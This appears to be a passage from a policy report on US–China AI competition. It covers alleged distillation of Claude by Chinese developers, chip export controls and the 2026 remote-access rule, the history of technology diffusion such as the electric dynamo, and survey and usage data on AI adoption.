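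Epoch AI gives several reasons why a follower cannot rely on distillation alone. Much smaller models cannot store all of the teacher model's knowledge. Distilled models may do well on particular tests and poorly elsewhere. A leading company can keep its best model to itself or sell it only to selected customers. Reasoning skill usually requires reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on many tasks, so the follower still has to build those tasks and pay for the training.

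Distillation requires little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. If Anthropic had blocked 95% of that traffic, MiniMax would still have had 5 billion. Safeguards therefore have to block nearly all of a campaign's traffic to leave a developer with too little data, although a developer who wants broad skills needs more than one who wants only R1's mathematical skills.

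### Signs of distillation in Chinese models

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank that promotes American technological leadership, collected Anthropic's allegations in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026). Anthropic attributed at least 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and counted about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax reportedly redirected almost half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. In September, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026). Either Moonshot's campaign had grown or Anthropic had become better at detecting it.

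These figures come from Anthropic, which would gain from a crackdown, and they do not closely match the quality of the models. DeepSeek has by far the lowest count, yet its R1 brought China within about 3 points of the American frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index in January 2025, the smallest gap on SCSP's chart. DeepSeek may also have distilled other companies' models, but Anthropic cannot see that activity. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers made real advances and that converging test scores do not prove distillation was the cause.

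A better test compares skills that a rival can copy through distillation with skills that it cannot. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so a rival's model could learn little about hacking from Claude's public answers. In July 2026 British and American government testers measured the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. They switched off the filters on the American models to measure their full ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results.

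| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws exploited to gain full control of the target | 20 of 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps completed in a 32-step simulated network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

On the general index, Kimi K3 is only about 5 points behind Claude Fable 5. Distillation would produce this pattern of a small gap in skills visible in Claude's answers and a large gap in skills that the filters hide. But the same pattern would appear if American companies had spent more compute on training for these tasks, or if Moonshot had concentrated on popular benchmarks. Moonshot denies that K3's performance comes from distillation and credits changes to the model's design.

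### Chip controls from 2022 to 2025

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and of the equipment to make them, to China in October 2022. Nvidia could still sell the H800 there until Washington banned it a year later. Nvidia then sold the H20, another chip designed for the Chinese market, until Washington banned that too in April 2025. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which mainly hurt Chinese companies that were designing their own chips.

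Despite the controls, the gap between Chinese and American models on SCSP's chart shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, before widening to about 9 by November. This is partly because controls stop new purchases but leave old chips running. If a company adds no chips while the world's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, its share falls to 30% of its former size after one year and 9% after two. Chinese companies could also legally buy the H800 or the H20 for much of that time, so the shortage was milder than the date of the first rule suggests.

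Critics of the controls treated DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei replied the same month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s worth around $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American laboratories had. The H800s had probably arrived before the ban, the H20s were still legal, and any H100s must have been smuggled. Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied fully with the controls.

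Amodei also argued that DeepSeek's low training cost was unremarkable. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given ability falls about fourfold a year. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, most of a year after Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so by then a model as good as Sonnet should have cost a third to a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse by a factor of about two, so it should have cost about an eighth as much. DeepSeek reported a cost of about $6 million for V3, against a few tens of millions for Sonnet, so on these figures the saving was no larger than the trend predicted.

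Amodei's argument also weakens the idea that scarcity made DeepSeek inventive, because a company with 50,000 chips was not very short of them. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, expected the real test in 2026 and 2027, when the best models would need millions of chips, and he thought only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them. By late 2026 Chinese developers were still only months behind, but they had been renting restricted chips abroad, so nobody had yet tried well-enforced controls. Supporters of the controls can always blame such gaps, so their claim is hard to test until the gaps are closed.

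### Permission to sell the H200

In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would loosen the restrictions and let Nvidia sell the H200 in China. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and about the same processing speed, which is about twice the rated speed of Huawei's newest chip. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect. Officials would judge applications case by case, and Nvidia could ship to China at most half as much as it sold to American customers. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in BIS's announcement that such sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

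The permission seems to have had little effect on China's chip supply. Official Nvidia exports have paused since, and Huawei has become China's main source of AI compute. The measured model lag shortened in early 2026, but chips ordered after January are very unlikely to have been used to train models released in April.

Chinese companies also had access to chips in data centres abroad. Quartz (2026) discusses whether they had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are far more powerful than the H200, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the necessary licences. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement had applied to such subsidiaries since November 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the uncertainty to the withdrawal of the Biden administration's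 AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that never took effect in practice. Under the guidance, Chinese companies could still rent chips that others owned.

### The rule on overseas data centres

Washington restricted the renting of remote access to advanced chips on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule controls the chips, not the cloud service. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, or passes it on abroad, needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. A data centre that takes on such customers after the chips arrive needs a licence then, and those that already serve them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get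 one. Officials decide case by case, and the requirement does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of the regulators' measure of processing performance. That is about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and work as one.

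An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers usually use for training. At 40% of that speed, 750 of them would need about five months for a training run the size of R1's. A run the size of o1's, on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its size, would take more than four years. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres to answer customers' requests, but it could not join them into one large training run without crossing the threshold. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than inference.

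The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that chips will end up elsewhere. Companies with American parents are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. The Commerce Department threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

The timing makes the rule's effects hard to judge. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. A headline on The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* puts the Nvidia chip sales to China at more than $7 billion. Suppliers may therefore have become more cautious regardless of the rule. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures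 Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has threatened to retaliate, which could have further effects.

### The first week

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Business Times, gave the earliest account of the consequences on 26 November, a week after the rule took effect. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as its predecessor, and one source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, matches models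 with 2 to 3 trillion.

Moonshot rents most of its training compute and prefers foreign suppliers, so it is more exposed to the new rule. It released major versions of Kimi in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. If it loses all its overseas compute, it expects the interval between releases to grow from six months to a year or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. Longer intervals would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release as the last one, because a model falls further behind every month until its successor arrives. Moonshot's latest model is three months old on average with releases every six months and would be six months old with releases every twelve, so the average lag would grow by three months.

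All of these claims come from unnamed Reuters sources, and neither company had commented. Chinese companies have a reason to blame American rules for ordinary delays, and a model four times the size of its predecessor might well be late anyway. The sources also describe Moonshot's prospects if it lost all overseas compute, which has not happened.

The order of events helps to separate the effects of the two restrictions in one case. A model due in November needs most of its training compute before then, so the rule on data centres cannot explain why Z.ai missed its original date. The safeguards against distillation can explain it, if the source is right. They also affected Moonshot, which Constantin reports has turned to Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy. Restricting model outputs is a weak control while some strong models remain easier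 to distil.

Some of the other evidence does not depend on the same sources. The Taiwanese news site yam News cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and a report in The Information that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell compute in Indonesia. The Business Times reports that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, while Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Tencent said its next model would be late, according to an analyst quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), and Alibaba expected slower cloud growth until 2028. These reports suggest that the rule is cutting Chinese companies' access to chips, but they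 cannot show how much weaker Chinese models will be as a result.

In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) forecasts a new lag of up to nine months, which is within the range that testers had measured before November. If β is close to 1 and overseas compute and distillation have been making up for a shortage of chips, the lag should grow well beyond nine months over the next year or two. If the lag settles around nine months while enforcement continues, a lower β will look more plausible.

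### Do controls speed up Chinese chips?

Critics argue that the controls defeat their own purpose by creating a protected market for Chinese chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay, cites Huawei's attempt to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China as a sign of how hard it is to slow Chinese companies down. It adds that the controls deprive Nvidia, ASML and other suppliers of revenue that would have paid for research. Learning curves strengthen the argument. If Chinese developers have to use Huawei's chips, Huawei makes more of them and its costs fall, and its customers find and fix problems in its software. Washington accepted a version of this argument when it allowed sales of the H200.

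DeepSeek failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but Huawei's cloud service uses those chips to run finished DeepSeek models for customers. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. Three years earlier, most Chinese developers would have used Nvidia chips for this work.

Serving a finished model is easier than training one. Inference depends heavily on memory bandwidth, where Huawei's chips come closest to Nvidia's, and less on the network connections that cause trouble in large training runs. The use of Ascend chips to run DeepSeek's models therefore shows that Chinese chips can take over part of deployment, which frees Nvidia chips for training. It does not show that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's in training frontier models.

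Quantity is the larger obstacle to replacing foreign cloud compute with Huawei's chips. Chinese companies were on course to use slightly more foreign cloud compute in 2026 than Huawei will make that year, so Huawei would have to more than double its output to replace it. Controls on chips raise demand for Huawei's Ascend chips, but controls on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory limit how many it can make. According to yam News, people familiar with the matter estimate that compute inside China could not make up for what Moonshot would lose abroad.

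It is also unclear how much the controls on AI chips contributed to Huawei's progress. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh points out that President Trump tried to cripple Huawei in his first term, years before those controls existed, and the company already had reason to do without American suppliers. Without the 2022 rules, Huawei would probably have kept developing Ascend chips but sold fewer of them, because Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's. Training a frontier model entirely on Ascend chips would be much stronger evidence for the critics than running DeepSeek's finished models on them. Moonshot, which now plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, may be one of the first to try.

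## Past technology transitions and the gap between invention and use

A country gains little from a lead in AI models until its companies and public offices use them. Earlier technologies often took decades to be put to use, and the country that used them best was not always the inventor. Economists who study diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use, distinguish how soon a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people there then use it.

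### How soon technologies arrived

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) gives the best-known estimate of how long countries take to adopt new technologies. It covers 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries, and finds that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. An earlier draft (2008) gives an average of 47 years and a median of 35.

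Comin and Hobijn inferred adoption dates from yearly figures such as steamship tonnage or the number of cars in use. In their model, the use of a technology grows fastest just after it arrives and then slows, and this pattern differs between countries only in its starting date and level. Once they allow for income and a steady trend, the remaining growth is proportional to 1 ÷ (years since adoption). This growth is therefore ten times as fast five years after adoption as it is fifty years after, so fast growth at a given date points to a late start.

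Comin and Hobijn date steam and motor ships from an American patent of 1788, and their method puts adoption at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Japanese companies ran steamships well before 1901, so these dates mark when the fleet seems to have begun growing, and the first ship may have come much earlier. Comin and Hobijn also threw out about a third of their 1,278 estimates, mostly because these implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

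The average lag between a technology's invention and its use shrank by 4.3 years for every decade later that the technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it started long before computers.

### How deeply countries used them

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017; final version 2018) measured when 25 technologies arrived in 139 countries and how intensively they were used. On a chart of a technology's use over time, later arrival moves a country's curve to the right and less intensive use moves it down. The lag between invention and arrival averaged 42 years, ranging from 6 for the internet to 130 for the mechanical spindles used in cotton mills. Intensity of use outside the West, defined as 17 rich countries including Japan, was 47% of the Western level.

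The table shows what their trend lines imply for technologies invented at three dates.

| Year of invention | Typical lag in the West | Typical lag elsewhere | Intensity elsewhere, relative to the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

The extra time that new technologies took to reach the rest of the world, compared with the West, shrank from about 42 years to 4, but the gap in how intensively they were used grew. Comin and Mestieri calculate that these two trends together would have widened the income gap between the West and other countries 2.9-fold between 1820 and 2000. The gap actually widened 3.9-fold. Late arrival explains a large part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and shallow use explains it in the twentieth.

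These figures mostly compare rich countries with poor ones. The United States and China both get new AI models within months, so their arrival dates cannot differ by decades, though their depth of use could still differ greatly. But this method measures "intensity" as whatever remains after allowing for income, arrival date and general trends. That remainder combines skills, taxes, credit, roads and anything else that affects use, so it cannot show which of these a government should change.

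### The electric dynamo

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why productivity growth had slowed while computers were spreading through the American economy. He compared computers with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. Dynamos and electric motors were on sale by the 1880s, but American manufacturing gained little from them until the 1920s. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) traces how factories changed in those forty years.

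In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and a broken shaft could stop work in a whole room.

The first owners to buy large electric motors usually put them where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. One such motor drove 1,200 looms in a Connecticut textile mill. Owners could bring in power from a distant dam or coal depot, but work on the factory floor went on as before.

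In the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft. They could then switch off idle groups, which typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so even in the best case this reduced those costs by less than 1%.

The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. At first most engineers advised against it, because the separate motors needed five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor. But unit drive made the shafts unnecessary. Managers could arrange machines in the order the work moved, and cranes could travel where the shafts had been. Roofs carried less weight, so buildings could be lighter. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines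 and workers.

Engineers therefore knew about these gains about twenty years before most factories achieved them. The table combines Devine's figures with the 1919 share of electric power from *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
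|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by about 12% in the decade to 1919 and by 72% in the following decade. Total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

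David and Wright give two main reasons for the delay. Old factories still worked, so it did not pay to tear them down to get a better layout, and electricity from regional power companies did not become cheap until after about 1914. In the 1920s many firms were investing in new plants anyway and could design them around unit drive.

Electricity was one of several causes of the surge in productivity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly wages relative to prices were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which pushed employers to use labour more efficiently. Ford had also openly promoted its assembly-line methods, and other manufacturers copied them. Still, productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Industries that electrified more also tended to gain more output per unit of capital.

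Britain electrified later than the United States but more quickly. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. British manufacturers could adopt a well-developed technology without repeating the Americans' mistakes, but their total factor productivity grew by only about 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937. David and Wright attribute part of the difference between the two countries' productivity growth to schooling. American high schools supplied large numbers of workers who could read, calculate and learn new routines, while British apprenticeships declined without an adequate replacement. A country can therefore catch up in adoption and still gain much less from the technology.

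### Ding's theory of diffusion and great powers

Jeffrey Ding applies this idea to rivalry between states in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues against an older theory that a country rises by dominating new, fast-growing industries and collecting monopoly profits until others catch up. In that theory, the main gains come early and in a few sectors.

Ding starts from general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses throughout the economy and depend on other inventions and changes to be useful. Those changes take a long time, so the gains come late and across many industries. They go to the country that spreads the technology most widely, even if another country invented it or sells the most advanced products. In his account, a broad supply of ordinary engineers and technicians, along with the schools and common standards that connect them to industry,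 helps a country do this more than elite scientists do.

Ding's first case is Britain's rise between about 1780 and 1840. The older theory attributes it to cotton textiles and a British lead in invention. Ding gives more weight to the spread of iron machinery through many trades, since steam engines came into wide use too late to explain Britain's early lead. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics, many of them trained through apprenticeships, who could build, install and repair machines. For example, Louis-Nicolas Robert invented the papermaking machine in France in the 1790s, but engineers in Britain turned it into a commercial success.

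Between 1870 and 1914 the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy. Germany had the stronger chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, so under the older theory one would expect more from Germany. Ding attributes the American rise to interchangeable manufacture, the use of machine tools to make parts so uniform that any part fits any copy of the product. The method spread from firearms to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. British engineers had pioneered many machine tools, but American technical colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and the profession developed common standards for parts. Ding thinks electricity spread too late to explain the change, which fits Devine's figure of 25% for 1909.

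In the third case, from about 1960 to 2000, Japan did not overtake the United States as the leading economy, though many Americans had expected it to. Japan led in consumer electronics and, for part of the 1980s, in memory chips, but it was slower than the United States to use computers in the rest of its economy. Ding attributes the United States' faster computerisation to its universities, which opened computer science and software engineering courses to far more students than Japan's did.

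### How well the theory holds up

Ding chose his cases because the older theory relies on them, so they are a fair place to challenge it. But there are only three, and several technologies might have mattered in each. If a historian gives most weight to the one that spread at the right time, the match in timing is no longer independent evidence for Ding's theory. The broad concept of a general-purpose technology makes that choice easier. David and Wright complain that published lists of such technologies have grown so long that they may include more revolutions than could have happened.

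The three cases also differ in how well they separate invention from diffusion. Only the second clearly sets one country's strength in an advanced industry against another's strength in spreading a technology. Britain in the first case and the United States in the third did a great deal of both invention and diffusion. A defender of the older theory could say that America led in software and microprocessors, the industries that mattered most after 1980, while Japan led in less important ones.

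The long-run data have the same problem. Comin and Hobijn note that the United States and Britain made most of the major inventions of the past two centuries and also adopted new technologies much faster than other countries. Japan is the most useful exception. It took about as long as other industrial countries to adopt nineteenth-century inventions and less time to adopt twentieth-century ones. It adopted the basic oxygen furnace, an Austrian steelmaking process, five years earlier than the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its income per person rose from 42% of the OECD average in 1870 to 126% in 1980.

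Even in Japan's case, growth may have caused some of the adoption. Richer countries buy more cars, telephones and computers whatever made them rich. In *World Technology Usage Lags* (2006), Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries often trailed the United States in using a technology by a similar number of years as they trailed it in income. In *Technology Diffusion and Postwar Growth* (2010), Comin and Hobijn found that the countries that caught up most with the United States after the Second World War also sped up their adoption, but either change could have caused the other. Comin and Mestieri allow for demand that rises in proportion to income, and their main trends hold when they relax that assumption, but they do not try to explain why intensity of use diverged.

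Comparisons between industries within one country are better evidence, because the industries share the same national income. Across American manufacturing industries in the 1920s, electrification was linked to capital productivity. This supports the claim that diffusion raises productivity, but it is weaker evidence about which country wins.

The evidence on skills is mixed as well. An earlier study by Comin and Hobijn found that human capital, type of government, openness to trade and use of earlier technologies were among the most important influences on how fast a country adopted technologies. The finding on human capital supports Ding's emphasis on education. But Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries rank in nearly the same order for one technology after another. The rankings should vary more if each technology depended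 mainly on its own kind of engineer. David and Wright likewise think American factories in the 1920s wanted high-school graduates because they were reliable and easy to train, not because they had learned about electricity. General schooling may matter more than a supply of specialists.

Most of the value of an invention usually goes to its users, though some inventors have profited enormously, as ASML has in lithography. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the social value of their advances in the second half of the twentieth century. The country where an invention is made can also lose the industry, as Britain did after William Perkin made the first commercially successful synthetic dye there in 1856. Ding's case is therefore strongest as a warning that leading a prominent new industry is not enough. There is much less evidence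 for his claim that the country with the widest diffusion rises furthest.

### Whether AI will spread in the same way

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) to argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish four stages, which are new AI methods, products built on them, people's first use of those products, and the reorganisation of work around them. Methods can improve quickly, but reorganisation depends on how fast people, companies and laws can change. They expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals. It had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but researchers who checked it in a hospital found that it missed two-thirds of the cases.

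Critics reply that AI, unlike electricity, can spread through infrastructure that already exists. To electrify in 1900, a factory owner had to buy motors, rebuild the plant and often generate the power on site. Today an office worker can open a chatbot on an existing computer, and the developer can upgrade the model for every customer overnight. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project added that professionals had already begun to use chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve.

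Recent diffusion data partly support the critics. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended Comin and Mestieri's method to 31 technologies.

| Technology | Average lag after invention | Intensity in developing countries, relative to advanced ones |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 49 years | 46% |
| Personal computers | 14 years | 50% |
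| Internet | 6 years | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2 years | 135% |
| Solar power | 56 years | 81% |
| Electric cars | 37 years | 76% |

Digital technologies arrived much faster than physical ones of the same era. The internet arrived in six years, but developing countries still used it less than half as intensively as advanced ones. Fink and colleagues measured 4G, which appears to reverse this pattern, by how many people live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. 4G was also an upgrade to mobile networks that most countries already had.

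The measured lag between invention and use depends heavily on the starting date chosen. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although Americans were driving electric cars in the 1890s. AI's lag also looks very short if measured from ChatGPT in 2022, but more than sixty years long if measured from the first artificial neural networks in the 1950s.

Existing networks therefore remove one cause of delay, the wait for the technology to arrive, but people still have to change how they work. The need for such changes held back electrification long after the motors were available. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about popular chatbots, since a large number of users is weak evidence of how many hours they use them or for what. Surveys of AI use have to measure both to settle the question.

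AI could also shorten the reorganisation itself because, unlike an electric motor, an AI model can write software, convert old records and draft new procedures. This would help most in office work and least where the obstacle is a safety rule, a union agreement or a building. David and Wright warned in 1999 against using the dynamo's timetable to forecast the spread of computers, because the path depends on choices that companies and governments have yet to make. American productivity growth sped up from about 1995 to 2004, as the comparison with the dynamo had led some economists to hope, but then slowed again.

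The value of a lead in models also depends on how long the reorganisation takes. Suppose the leading country gets a new kind of model seven months before its rival, but the rival reorganises its economy 30% faster. If the leader needs ten years, the rival needs 7.7 and finishes more than a year and a half ahead. If the leader needs only one year, the rival finishes about four months behind. The two finish together when the leader needs about two and a half years. Electrification took far longer than that, so if AI adoption took as long, the rival's faster adoption would matter more than the leader's seven-month lead in models.

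## Surveys and usage data on AI adoption

The United States has the best AI models, but it is unclear whether it uses AI more than China does. Microsoft's usage logs show that the share of people using AI is nearly twice as high in the United States as in China, while several business surveys put China level or ahead. The sources disagree largely because they cover different people and define use differently.

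### Usage logs and official counts

The widest comparison between countries is Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter, so someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as someone who works with one all day. Microsoft starts from anonymous records of over a billion Windows devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), and adjusts for other devices, internet access and population.

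| Economy | Users, first half of 2025 | Users, first quarter of 2026 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 70.1% | 1 |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 63.4% | 2 |
| Norway | 45.3% | 48.6% | 3 |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 37.1% | 16 |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% | 21 |
| Japan | 16.7% | 22.5% | 48 |
| India | 14.2% | 17.6% | 63 |
| China | 15.4% | 16.4% | 69 |

None of the three countries with the highest AI adoption rates has built a frontier model. Adoption among working-age people in the United States reached 33.0% in the second quarter of 2026, but the country still ranked 21st, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

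American models also raise AI use abroad. Microsoft links the jump in South Korea to the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models, and the jump in Japan to similar gains in Japanese. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 11 percentage points in South Korea and by 5 in the United States. A lead in models therefore increases deployment, but much of the benefit goes to users in other countries.

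The Chinese figure is the least reliable in the table. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft has limited coverage in parts of China. Microsoft estimates that the Chinese share rose by only 0.1 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 3.0 in Vietnam and 6.4 in South Korea, and it places China below India.

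Chinese official counts of AI users are much higher than Microsoft's estimate. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a think-tank commentary, converts Microsoft's 15.4% into about 150 million working-age users. The China Internet Network Information Center, the state body that surveys internet use, counted 515 million generative AI users in June 2025 and 602 million that December. Many Chinese people use AI through phone apps, which Windows records don't capture, and Microsoft's adjustment for other devices may not make up for this.

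The Chinese count comes from a survey, so it is best compared with an American survey. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2025. If all 515 million Chinese users were aged 15 to 64, they would make up 53% of that age group. Some are younger or older, so the real share is lower. By these surveys, the United States was probably a little ahead in mid-2025, but by a much smaller margin than in Microsoft's figures. China has over four times as many people of working age, so it has more users in total on any of these measures.

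AI developers also study their own logs. Anthropic's Economic Index classifies samples of conversations with Claude by task and by country. In the September 2025 edition, Claude use was 3.6 times as high as expected from the working-age population in the United States, and 4.6 times as high in Singapore. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the index cannot compare adoption in the United States and China. It is more useful for measuring how much work users delegate to AI. Anthropic found that businesses connecting Claude to their own software handed over whole tasks in 77% of cases, compared with about half for people typing into the chatbot.

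### Surveys of firms and workers

CSIS also compared two older surveys of American and Chinese organisations, one by the software company SAS with the research firm Coleman Parkes and one by the consultancy McKinsey. The accounting firm KPMG has since published another, which Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports on.

| Survey | What counted as use | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | The organisation uses generative AI | 65% | 83% |
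| McKinsey, March 2025 | The respondent uses AI | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
| KPMG, October 2026 | The company has deployed AI agents in its technology or IT departments | 69% (all countries) | 81% |

SAS found American organisations slightly ahead of Chinese ones on the stricter question of whether they had fully implemented AI. In McKinsey's survey, 57% of respondents in North America and 56% in Greater China regularly used AI for work. In North America, 15% used it only for work and 42% also used it privately, compared with 25% and 31% in Greater China. SAS and KPMG both sell AI products or advice, and companies that are interested in AI may be more willing to answer their surveys.

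*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful survey, but it leaves out China. It covers nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Two central banks, a regional branch of the US Federal Reserve and an Australian university asked identical questions between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. Of the firms surveyed, 69% actively used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but the average across executives was only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

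Rewording a survey question can change the measured adoption rate as much as a year of actual adoption does. The US Census Bureau surveys a rotating sample of over a million businesses. Until late 2025 it asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. It then asked about AI in any business function, and the figure rose to about 17%. The Census figure is far below 69%, probably in part because it gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a large manufacturer.

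The highest adoption figures come from a survey of Chinese professionals by the recruitment website Zhaopin, Peking University and others, cited by the state media outlet Xinhua. It found that 97.5% used AI tools at least once a week, up from about 78% a year earlier, and 47.8% used them daily. Professionals reachable through a recruitment website are mostly office workers, so the survey provides little evidence about AI use in factories, farms or shops. The same organisations found that 59.7% of companies had used "digital employees" to some degree, and that 13.4% had included them in their formal headcount and given them performance targets.

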